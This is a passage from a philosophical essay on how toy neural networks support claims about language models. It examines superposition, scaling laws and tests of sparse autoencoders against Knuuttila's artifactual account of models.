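| 0.964 to 1 | Hexagon |
| 0.938 | Pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | Pentagon or four-sided |
| 0.811 | Four-sided |
| 0.671 | Triangle or four-sided |
| 0.426 | Pentagon with positive biases |

At the highest sparsities, networks that started from the noisy four-sided arrangement seldom reached the hexagon. Many had one or more "dead" features, which began with a small weight and a large negative bias. The ReLU keeps the output of such a feature at zero, so small changes to its weights don't change the loss and training can't revive it. Neubauer and Assis think dead features are the main reason the random starts had a higher loss on average. A few extra runs suggested that larger training steps would have produced hexagons more often.

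Runs that started from the hexagon usually worked well, even at low sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.426, however, some ended in a four-sided arrangement with a loss of about 0.25, while the better ones reached about 0.15. Neubauer and Assis describe the project as incomplete and say they were sometimes "just doing stuff", so these details are less certain than the proofs of Chen and colleagues.

The two studies also used different hexagons. Neubauer and Assis's hexagon has columns of length √2 and biases of −1, and they note that it differs from the lowest-loss solution Chen and colleagues analysed. The difference probably comes from the data. Neubauer and Assis set every active feature to 1, so a single active feature gives an output of 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network makes no error. Chen and colleagues drew the active values evenly between 0 and 1. On their data,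 the same weights would give a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is higher than the loss of either their hexagon or their pentagon.

We can therefore use sparsity and width to find which arrangement has the lowest loss, but not which one a particular network has learned. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the 2022 phase diagrams, which record where training ended up. A trained network that drops a feature may have had bad initial weights rather than too little room to store the feature.

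### What a how-possibly claim needs

The artifactual account fits this work on incidental polysemanticity well. Like Tobin's model and the repressilator, which Knuuttila treats as studies of possible mechanisms, the network doesn't have to resemble any particular target. Lecomte et al. claim that a neural network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has neurons to spare, and building one such network is enough to establish this.

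Resemblance matters again when the claim is about a particular target. Wirling (2022) argues in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* that people can learn what is possible for a real system by studying a model that is similar to it in the relevant respects. On this view, someone who says that the shared neurons in GPT-2 could be incidental needs reason to think that GPT-2 has something with the same effect as the penalty and that its features rarely occur together.

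Lecomte et al. can challenge the inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition without settling what causes polysemanticity in language models. To draw that inference about a language model, researchers now need some evidence against incidental sharing in that model, such as more recoverable features than neurons.

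## From a small network's width to the loss of language models

Most of the studies so far examined small networks and left large ones for later work. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the width of a small network, worked out why its loss fell as it grew wider, and then looked for the same pattern in open language models.

The pattern they wanted to explain is the neural scaling law, the observation that larger language models have lower loss and that the improvement follows a power law. For a model of width m, we can write it as

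L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that extra width doesn't remove, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent a says how quickly the rest falls. If a is 1, doubling the width halves the first term, and if a is 0.5, doubling removes only 29 per cent of it. The law is well established, but its origin is not.

### Changing the superposition without changing the data

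Liu, Liu and Gore kept the structure of the 2022 superposition network, with a ReLU and a single weight matrix. They made some features more common than others, as words and concepts are in language, and counted errors on all features equally.

They also needed to control how much superposition the network used. They did this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, because raising the sparsity would have changed the data and made the losses hard to compare. Under strong decay, only common features appear often enough for their weights to grow. The columns of weights for rare features shrink towards zero, leaving the network storing roughly as many features as it has dimensions, which is weak superposition. To get strong superposition, they reversed the decay so that it pushed every column towards length 1, and the network then stored all the features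 in overlapping directions. They could now train both kinds of network on the same data and vary m in each.

### When the network drops the rare features

Under weak superposition, a network of width m keeps roughly the m most common features. Nearly all of its loss comes from inputs in which one of the other features is active, so the loss is proportional to the sum of those features' frequencies.

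Suppose the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. If α is above 1 and there are very many features, the frequencies from rank m onwards add up to an amount roughly proportional to m^−(α−1). The loss is then a power law in the width, with exponent α − 1. Doubling the width halves the loss when α is 2, but cuts it by only 13 per cent when α is 1.2. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the loss falls exponentially too. In this regime, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

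Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, which is the case α = 1. The sum from rank m to rank n is then about ln(n/m). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, widening the network from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the sum by 18 per cent, from 3.9 to 3.2. A language model that worked this way, with words as its features, would gain fairly little from doubling its width.

### When the network stores everything

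Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between features. We can estimate the size of these overlaps by considering two columns of length 1 that point in random directions in m dimensions. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first column lies along the first axis, the angle between the columns stays the same, and their overlap (the dot product) is the first coordinate of the second column. The squares of that column's m coordinates add up to 1, and each has the same average because the direction is random, so the squared overlap averages 1/m.

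The mean squared overlap is therefore 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 1/√m in size. These values are 0.01 and 0.1 at m = 100, and 0.005 and 0.071 at m = 200.

When one feature is active, it leaks into the outputs of all the others. With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, the squared leaks add up to about 10 times the squared signal. Even after the ReLU removes the negative half, the error is larger than if the network output nothing, so the network needs negative biases to suppress the leaks. If the active feature has a value of 1, the typical leak is 0.1, and a bias of −0.3 removes almost all of the leaks. But it also lowers the active feature's output by 0.3, which leaves a squared error of 0.09. At m = 200, the leaks are smaller, so a bias of −0.21 is enough and the squared error is 0.045. The network can recover some of the lost signal by lengthening its columns, which changes the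 constant. The errors still shrink in proportion to the typical overlap, so the loss shrinks roughly as 1/m.

Training arranges the columns non-randomly, but even the best arrangement would have a mean squared overlap only slightly below that of random directions. By a standard result in geometry, n columns of length 1 in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0090, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

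This argument does not use the feature frequencies, which is consistent with what Liu, Liu and Gore found. In their trained networks, the loss under strong superposition fell roughly as 1/m for a broad range of frequency distributions. They therefore call the scaling robust, although the loss can fall faster than 1/m when a few features are far more common than the rest.

### What they measured in language models

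Liu, Liu and Gore then studied four families of open language models, each with models of several widths: OPT from Meta, GPT-2 from OpenAI, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They examined the output head, the last table of weights, which turns the final hidden activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The head has one list of weights per token. They treated each token as a feature and its list of weights as that feature's direction.

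The smallest GPT-2 model has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its token directions can't all be at right angles. It could still have left the rare tokens unrepresented, as the weakly superposed toy network did. The researchers found that the language models' heads represent all their tokens, and concluded that these models are in the strong superposition regime.

For random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/768, or about 0.0013. In the real heads, the overlaps shrank as width increased, roughly as expected, but Liu, Liu and Gore describe these measurements as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

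They did fit the loss, combining all four families, and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent from the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. That law uses the number of parameters (weights and biases) instead of the width, with an exponent of about 0.35. The number of parameters in those models grew roughly as the 2.5th power of the width, so the exponent for width is 0.88 ± 0.06.

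If the exponent is 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss. That is close to the 50 per cent the theory predicts and far from the 18 per cent in the Zipf example. But both error ranges lie entirely below the predicted exponent of 1, so the theory is at best approximately right about these models.

The fit is also flexible, with 18 adjustable parameters, most of which describe the part of the loss that does not depend on width. The exponent is sensitive to this part. Suppose that models with widths of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 have losses of 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. If the floor L₀ is 2, the remainders are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the exponent is exactly 1. If the floor is 1.9, the remainders are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.225, and the exponent over the whole range is about 0.7. The researchers estimated the floors from the data, but the stated uncertainty assumes that the form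 of the equation is right.

Wider models within a family also usually have more layers. In *Inverse depth scaling from most layers being similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti, Liu and Gore, three of whom worked on the 2025 study, argue that loss also falls in inverse proportion to depth. If they are right, a fit that uses only width may attribute to width some of the improvement that comes from depth.

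### How well the toy matches its target

| | Small network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Varied on its own | Varies along with depth and number of weights |
| Features | Known input coordinates | Tokens, standing in for unknown features |
| Squared overlaps | About 1/m | Roughly 1/m, with a lot of scatter |
| Width-dependent loss | Falls about as 1/m | Falls about as 1/m^0.91 |
| Degree of superposition | Set by weight decay | Strong in the models measured, but not varied |
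| Relations between features | Independent | Words depend on one another and on context |
| Layers | One compression, then a read-out | Many layers before the output head |
| Task | Recover the input | Predict the next token |

Overlap and loss change with width in roughly the same way in the network and the language models. The two differ in most other ways, and Liu, Liu and Gore discuss several of these differences.

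The change of task is probably the least serious. Language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next, rather than squared error. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that this loss should scale in the same way, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose overlaps add a small, independent random error to each token's score, with mean zero and variance v. Positive and negative errors cancel to a first approximation, and the remainder adds about v/2 to the loss, or less if the model is confident about the next token. Since v is proportional to the squared overlaps, it falls as 1/m, and so does the extra loss.

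Independence matters more. When Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 network on word records from real text, it gave related words similar directions, and some of the overlap helped. An output head may do something similar with "Monday" and "Tuesday", which are plausible in many of the same places. If so, the mean squared overlap mixes harmful interference with useful similarity and no longer directly measures how much loss the overlaps cause.

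The missing layers seem to me the hardest difference to dismiss, because they could account for much of the loss. The toy network receives the correct answer as its input and only has to reproduce it, whereas a language model has to work out the answer. If it hasn't learned the capital of Mongolia, it will give too little probability to "Ulaanbaatar" even if every token in its vocabulary has its own direction. Wider models learn more and compute more in each layer, which also reduces the loss. The toy network has no counterpart to these improvements.

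### What an exponent near 1 is evidence for

The fitted exponent does count against weak superposition, in which a model keeps the most common features and drops the rest. If language models did this with tokens, their loss should fall much more slowly with width than it does. This conclusion depends on treating tokens as the features.

Strong superposition is much harder to distinguish from other mechanisms that lead to the same exponent. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that two of the rival explanations they discuss also give a loss proportional to 1/m. Averaging can produce this scaling without any shared directions. Suppose that m parts of a network independently estimate the same quantity, each with variance σ². The average of their estimates has variance σ²/m, so the squared error halves whenever m doubles. The 2026 study of depth relies on this kind of mechanism, suggesting that many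 layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) varies training time, where the 2025 study varied width, and reports that superposition again gives an exponent of about 1. An exponent near 1 isn't enough to identify superposition as the cause, however, because averaging has been proposed as the explanation for a similar exponent with depth.

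In Weisberg's terms, which Knuuttila borrows, agreement on the exponent shows dynamical fidelity, but the claim that superposition causes the scaling requires representational fidelity. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using these terms. They write that the measurements of the output heads "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling", and they treat a matching exponent as a reason for further tests.

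Liu, Liu and Gore could fairly reply that they matched more than an output, because they looked inside the models and found that the heads store all their tokens and that the overlaps shrink roughly as the theory predicts. Averaging predicts neither result. The theory could also have failed the test on overlaps. If all the token directions leaned slightly the same way, so that the average overlap was 0.1, the mean squared overlap could never fall below 0.01, however wide the model.

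I don't think it was a very demanding test, though. With 50,000 tokens and about a thousand dimensions, the mean squared overlap cannot be much below 1/m. The measurement shows that the token directions are fairly well spread out, which is useful, but they could be just as well spread out in a model whose loss depended mostly on something else, so we still lack evidence that the overlaps cause the loss.

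In the small network, the researchers could change the superposition without changing the data, and the exponent changed when they did. They could not make the same comparison in the language models they examined, because other people had already trained those models and all of them were in the strong superposition regime. Training language models of several widths, with and without a penalty that forces the head to drop rare tokens, would come closer to the original experiment. This would be expensive at a large scale but feasible for models the size of the smaller Pythias. The penalty might harm the models in other ways, so higher loss alone would prove little. A change in the exponent that matched the one predicted from the frequencies of the dropped tokens would be better evidence.

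The coefficient C may also help to separate the explanations, because two mechanisms with the same exponent need not have the same coefficient. Liu and Gore (2026) subtitled their follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, "If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients". In the overlap argument, C should rise slowly with the number of features, because the biases have to suppress more leaks. Simple averaging gives no reason to expect this rise. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2025 study, found a logarithmic factor of the kind the overlap argument suggests when they analyzed the 2022 network.

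An easier test would use models with a very small vocabulary. Some language models read and write text as bytes, of which there are only 256. A byte-level model with 1,024 dimensions can put all its output directions at right angles to each other, so overlaps between them need not raise its loss. If its loss keeps falling at the usual rate as it gets wider, overlaps in the output head can't be the reason. Defenders of superposition could then say that the features that matter are concepts represented in earlier layers, and that these concepts may still far outnumber the dimensions. That may well be true, but the evidence from the output heads would no longer support it directly, and researchers would have to find those features before they could measure how much they overlap.

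## Small networks as tests for interpretability tools

The sparse autoencoder is the main tool for finding the features inside a language model. It always returns a list of directions, whether or not the model uses them. Since there is no true list of a language model's features to check against, researchers test the tool on artificial data built from features they chose, and compare the directions it returns with the ones they put in.

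Researchers also use toy models to check interpretability tools against a known answer. A toy used this way doesn't have to resemble larger networks, whereas in the earlier cases people studied a small network because they hoped that larger ones behave like it. Often the toy is just a procedure that adds up a few known directions to produce synthetic activations, with no network involved.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

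A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network, which turns the activations from one layer of a language model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers often call these numbers latents, to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to match, and each latent has a direction in the activation space. The autoencoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by the latent's value. Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals. If the model stores features as overlapping directions and uses only a few at a time, the best way to rebuild its activations from a few directions should be to use the model's own feature directions.

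L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The BatchTopK design keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains it chooses L0 directly. Other designs penalize activity, so L0 depends on the strength of the penalty.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested searching for directions in this way. Within two years, researchers had gone from finding features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models to training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

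### Setting L0 too low or too high

Many researchers have treated L0 as a free choice. They compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the one with the lower error at a given L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value and that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

Their main toy dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles, so it contains no superposition. Some features are more common than others, many tend to occur together or apart, and 11 are active on average. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on these data with L0 set to 5, 11 or 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent mixed correlated features, and the latents for the most common features were the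 worst.

Even a small error in L0 can make an autoencoder's latents mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, in which one feature was correlated with the other four. They started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature, which was negative when the correlation was negative. In a language model, they would expect the latent for French poetry to contain a small negative component of a negatively correlated feature such as Harry Potter.

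One of their worked examples shows why training leads to the wrong answer. It has two features, "animal" and "dog", each with a strength of 1. "Animal" occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together with "dog" on another 40 per cent, and only one latent may be active at a time. If each latent points exactly at one feature, the autoencoder misses "dog" whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the "animal" latent instead points partly towards "dog", with "animal" and "dog" components in the ratio 6 to 4, the error falls to 0.154. The error falls to zero if one latent points at "animal" and the other points halfway between the two features. A single latent is then enough for every input, because "dog" never occurs alone, but no latent represents "dog" by itself.

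The same thing happened with 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who obtained the correct autoencoder for a language model might therefore reject it based on the usual plot.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, small changes away from the correct directions reduce the error. The proof leaves out biases, and its assumptions imply that a latent should pick up a positive component of even an uncorrelated feature. In their trained autoencoders, however, latents did not mix in uncorrelated features, and they mixed in negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. The biases probably explain the difference. A bias can supply a missing feature's average value, as in the 2022 network, so other latents help only with the part they can predict.

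### A diagnostic for language models

Latents that contain some of the same features should have more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute value of the cosine between the directions of every pair of latents. For example, two latents that should be at right angles but each contain the same third feature with a weight of 0.3 have a cosine of 0.09 instead of 0. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly 11 when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the true directions to overlap.

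They next trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, much like the toy model's. The curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a long range of L0, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Both curves rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200.

They could not check this value against the true features, which are unknown, so they compared it with results from sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can classify texts, for instance by language. Performance on more than 100 such tasks peaked near the bend. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

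Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the diagnostic's minimum in the toy model but for its bend in Gemma, and the main reason to trust the bend is that it agrees with probing. A language model may also not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so the setting may have been too low for some and too high for others. The researchers recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

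Probing itself needs checking, and known features can be used for this too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data and compared their scores on standard tests with how well they recovered the true features. On one test, which measures how well an autoencoder removes a misleading correlation, worse autoencoders scored higher at some settings. The large probing suite, the kind used for the L0 comparison, was the most reliable test, although it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. Going from an L0 of 10 to 200 is a much bigger change than the differences between those variants, so the evidence that very low L0 values are harmful seems fairly good.

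### Counting features without knowing them

Researchers would also like to know how much superposition a network uses when they don't know its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that relies on a sparse autoencoder. They run many inputs through it and calculate pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to latent i. The number of effective features is then

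F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. They divide F by the number of neurons and count any result above 1 as superposition. Four latents with equal shares give an F of 4. If one latent has 70 per cent of the activation and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6, because the less active latents add little.

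To check the measure, they trained 100 networks of the 2022 design, with 20 features and 5 neurons, at sparsities from almost 0 to almost 1. They could calculate the amount of superposition in these networks from the weights. They then trained an autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated the measure from the autoencoder alone. The values from the weights and the values from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94. A rival measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, worked well on the toy networks' own weights but failed on the autoencoders' weights.

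The correlation shows that the new measure ranks these networks roughly correctly, but not that its counts are right, because the correlation would be just as high if every count were twice the true one.

The researchers then applied the measure to networks whose features are unknown. Networks that reverse or sort short sequences never scored above 1, and their performance collapsed when the researchers compressed them further. The researchers suggest that such tasks lack sparse inputs, which would fit the 2022 results. In a network learning modular addition, the number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalise to new examples. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, so this is another case in which polysemanticity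 and superposition do not go together.

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. Surprisingly, Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the network. In image classifiers with two classes, the number of effective features rose by up to 100 per cent, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them.

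The check on toy networks gives this result only limited support. The toy features were independent, but those of an image classifier may not be. If adversarial training led the autoencoder to split single features among several latents, the count could rise without a change in superposition. The researchers acknowledge that real networks systematically violate their assumptions and advise using the counts only for comparison. They report both 5,600 and about 10,000 effective features for one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, which is another reason not to take the counts literally.

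### 165 settings and no recoveries

An autoencoder might recover features under some conditions and merge them under others, as in the example of "animal" and "dog". The mathematician Lionel Levine specified an experiment to map the boundary between these outcomes. Plascencia (2026) carried out part of it in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is normally active on one input in 32, but some come in nested pairs, in which the second never occurs without the first. The experiment varies the proportion of nested pairs (eleven values), the sparsity penalty (five) and the number of latents (128, 256 or 512), giving 165 combinations with 20 runs each. A run counts as a recovery only if every feature has its own latent pointing within about 18 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95).

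Levine's training procedure takes at least ten hours per combination, so Plascencia used it for only ten of them, a total of 200 runs. Plascencia used a faster and more common procedure for all 165 combinations, which added 3,300 runs, though a third of these had too few latents to recover every feature. None of the 3,500 runs recovered all the features, and none merged any features by the protocol's definition.

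The autoencoders instead ended up in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but their latents pointed in the wrong directions. In the ten combinations with Levine's procedure, the median feature's closest latent had an average cosine between 0.47 and 0.73. For comparison, the closest of 256 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.35. In the best combination of the larger grid, fewer than 5 per cent of features had a matching latent. The proportion of nested pairs made little difference. In the combination where Plascencia tried doubling the training length, the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

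The near-perfect rebuilding is weak evidence that the autoencoders found the right directions. The average input had between 4 and 8 active features, but the autoencoders used between 75 and 123 active latents. With more active directions than dimensions, an autoencoder can rebuild most activations even if its directions are wrong. L0 was at least twelve times too high in these runs, so the diffuse phase may be an extreme case of the problem Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at an L0 of 18. A stronger penalty did not solve the problem, since the strongest one produced some of the densest codes.

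Plascencia leaves open the possibility of recovering the features, citing theoretical work by David Klindt and colleagues that argues sparse coding can in principle recover features from superposition. The experiment therefore measures the gap between what the data allow and what a particular kind of autoencoder learns. Levine proved that the best possible dictionary for two nested features merges them, but the trained autoencoders didn't learn that dictionary either. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in the 2022 network between the best arrangement and the one that training produced.

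Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap in a toy model with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. They set L0 to the correct value of 20. When features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to recover the features. A BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, even with a looser threshold of 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

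These results suggest that Plascencia's finding may depend on the autoencoder's design, which is an older one with a simple penalty and none of the later improvements. The finding also comes from a single set of random feature directions. Nested features are both rarer and dependent on their partners, so the grid cannot separate the effects of rarity and dependence.

### What failing and passing show

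This use of toy models fits Knuuttila's account well. These researchers built an object to answer a question about a tool, and they didn't need to claim that 50 directions at right angles depict Gemma. They changed one setting at a time and knew the right answer because they had built it in.

A failure on a small network is informative because it can disprove a general claim. For example, the claim that sparse autoencoders recover sparse features stored as directions is false if they fail to recover even one set of such features, whether or not any language model has features like those. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe their larger benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". They think a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model, because the benchmark's features are directions by construction, as sparse autoencoders assume.

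Passing a test on a toy model shows much less than failing one. Given the correct L0 in both toy models, BatchTopK learned all 50 features in the first but almost none of the 3,200 in the other. Since its success didn't carry over from one toy model to another, we can't assume that it carries over to Gemma.

The last column of this table roughly indicates how hard each test is. It estimates how much the other active features interfere with reading any one feature, relative to that feature's strength. For k active features in random directions in d dimensions, this ratio is about √(k/d).

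| Test data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50-feature toy | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |

The same estimate for Gemma, with 2,304 dimensions and perhaps 200 active features, is 0.29. The toy with 3,200 features may therefore be harder than Gemma in this respect, and a defender of BatchTopK could attribute its failure to the difficulty of the test. The failure would still refute the general claim, but to conclude that a tool will fail on Gemma, we need some reason to think the toy is no harder.

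SynthSAEBench is in a better position here because its interference is lower than the estimate for Gemma. The best autoencoder still reached only 0.88 on a score that penalizes both missed features and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which made a perfect score harder to reach, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the models have features.

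To make success on the benchmark more informative, they also gave the features correlations, hierarchies and unequal frequencies. Several patterns familiar from language models then appeared. For example, the Matryoshka design, which has to rebuild the activations from nested subsets of its latents, was best at finding features despite rebuilding the activations relatively poorly. They take these patterns as a sign that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. This is some evidence, but they admit they do not know how to set the number of features or the strength of the correlations realistically, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" missing from the benchmark.

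The usual tests on real activations can't confirm success either. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma and a larger Llama model while holding the autoencoders' directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normally trained ones. One version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for some real learning. But if autoencoders with such restrictions can nearly match ordinary ones, a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

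To show that a toy network resembles a language model in the ways that matter, researchers would need to know roughly how many features the language model has, how many are active at once, and which ones occur together. They would currently estimate most of these with a sparse autoencoder.

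## What the account leaves unexplained about real models

The five network cases led to claims of quite different strength about other systems.

| Case | What researchers varied | What they learned about the small network | What they claimed about other systems | Warrant for that claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (Elhage and colleagues) | Density of the features; ReLU on or off | Rarer features share dimensions, but only with the ReLU | Superposition will probably appear in real networks | Agreement with earlier observations of larger networks |
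| Geometry (Elhage and colleagues; Bal) | Sparsity; features per dimension | Features form pairs, pentagons and other shapes, or overlap slightly with many others | Very little, since the 2022 authors doubted that the shapes would carry over | None from language models |
| Incidental sharing (Lecomte et al.) | Number of neurons | Neurons can mix features even when there is room to spare | Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition | One working counterexample |
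| Scaling (Liu, Liu and Gore) | Width; degree of superposition | Under strong superposition, loss falls roughly as 1/m | Superposition helps to explain why wider language models do better | A similar exponent and similar overlaps in four model families |
| Autoencoder tests (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; Plascencia) | L0; correlated or nested features | Autoencoders can rebuild activations well and still learn the wrong directions | Most public autoencoders have too low an L0 | A diagnostic and probing results on two language models |

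Only the claim about incidental sharing rests on the small network alone, because it concerns what some neural network can do, and the researchers built one that does it. The claims about superposition, scaling and L0 concern networks that other people trained, and most of the evidence for them came from examining those networks. Knuuttila's account explains the third column of the table well, but it explains the fourth less well.

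### The objection

1. By manipulating a toy network, researchers find out how its parts depend on one another.
2. A claim about a language model concerns a different system, where the same dependence may not hold.
3. Distributed justification tells us where support for a model's results can come from. It doesn't tell us which toy results to carry over to a language model, or how confidently.
4. So the artifactual account doesn't explain what entitles anyone to the claim about the language model.

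The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third needs a defence. The 2022 work provides one because it contains two results with similar support but very different prospects.

Elhage and colleagues found that rarer features pack more tightly, and that packed features form pentagons and other regular shapes. They expected the packing to appear in real networks but were much less confident that the shapes would. The sources of support alone give little reason for this difference, since outside groups reproduced parts of both results and both have links to established mathematics.

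Later work suggests that they were right about the shapes. According to Prieto and colleagues, people who look inside language models have found clusters of related features and ordered circles of features, such as the months of the year, but not the local regular shapes of 2022. The circle of months reflects which months turn up in the same passages, so January sits next to February. Prieto and colleagues got the same circle without training a network, by applying principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary) to their word records. The pentagon, one of the 2022 shapes, results from keeping unrelated features apart. Its features are interchangeable, so chance decides which ones become neighbours.

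They also explain why a network trained on text might not arrange its features in pentagons. To store features as in the 2022 paper, the network needs a column of weights of about length 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most, they add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the two sums are about 10,000 and 1,000. Any penalty on large weights therefore favours keeping only the m directions, which works well when words are correlated and badly when they are independent.

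So the pentagons depended on an assumption that ordinary text violates. The packing depends on fewer assumptions, since it also appears in networks that replace the ReLU with an odd power, compute absolute values, or have 10,000 features.

An artifactualist can use this to reply to the third premise. Knuuttila's triangulation includes comparing models with one another, and here the comparison does identify a result to carry over. The rule would be to keep whatever results hold when the builders change their assumptions. This is a good rule, and probably the best the account can offer, but it tests only the assumptions that somebody has thought to change. In all of these networks the designers chose the features, and most of the networks only recover their input. A result could hold in every variation so far and still depend on one of those two facts.

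### What artifactualists can reply

Knuuttila could answer the objection by saying that a theory of models needn't provide a general warrant for linking models to real systems, and that she never promised one. On her account, any such link is an achievement that researchers have to justify separately. The scaling work fits this account rather well. Liu, Liu and Gore developed their theory on a small network and then took separate measurements of language models. Those measurements are most of the reason to believe the claim about language models.

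But Knuuttila also criticises pragmatic theories of representation for not explaining how and why models give us knowledge. If the knowledge is about language models, her own account doesn't explain it either, because it leaves the explanation to the separate justification. Sartori similarly writes that everyone agrees scientists build models to answer questions, but that this is "terribly general" as an explanation of why models succeed.

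Sanches de Oliveira, a more radical artifactualist, wants to do without representation altogether. As Sartori reports it, his argument starts from the common view that whether a model represents something depends on its users. On that view, a model can represent its target very inaccurately, so the fact that it represents the target can't explain its success.

He would rather explain models the way we explain other tools. A butter knife can stand in for a screwdriver because both can turn a screw, and practice with one teaches something about using the other, but neither represents the other. He thinks a model similarly helps scientists when what they can do to it resembles what they can do to some other system. They learn by solving problems with it and never need to ask what it represents.

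The account works best for the autoencoder tests, where researchers are learning to use a tool. Someone who has watched latents blend together as L0 falls has learned what to look for when training an autoencoder on Gemma. The account works less well for the claim that superposition explains how a language model's loss falls with width, because the truth of that claim depends on language models, whatever anyone can do with a toy. Even the autoencoder lesson helps only if Gemma responds to a change in L0 as the toy did. Whether it does is again the question of whether the toy resembles the real model, this time in how it responds to manipulation.

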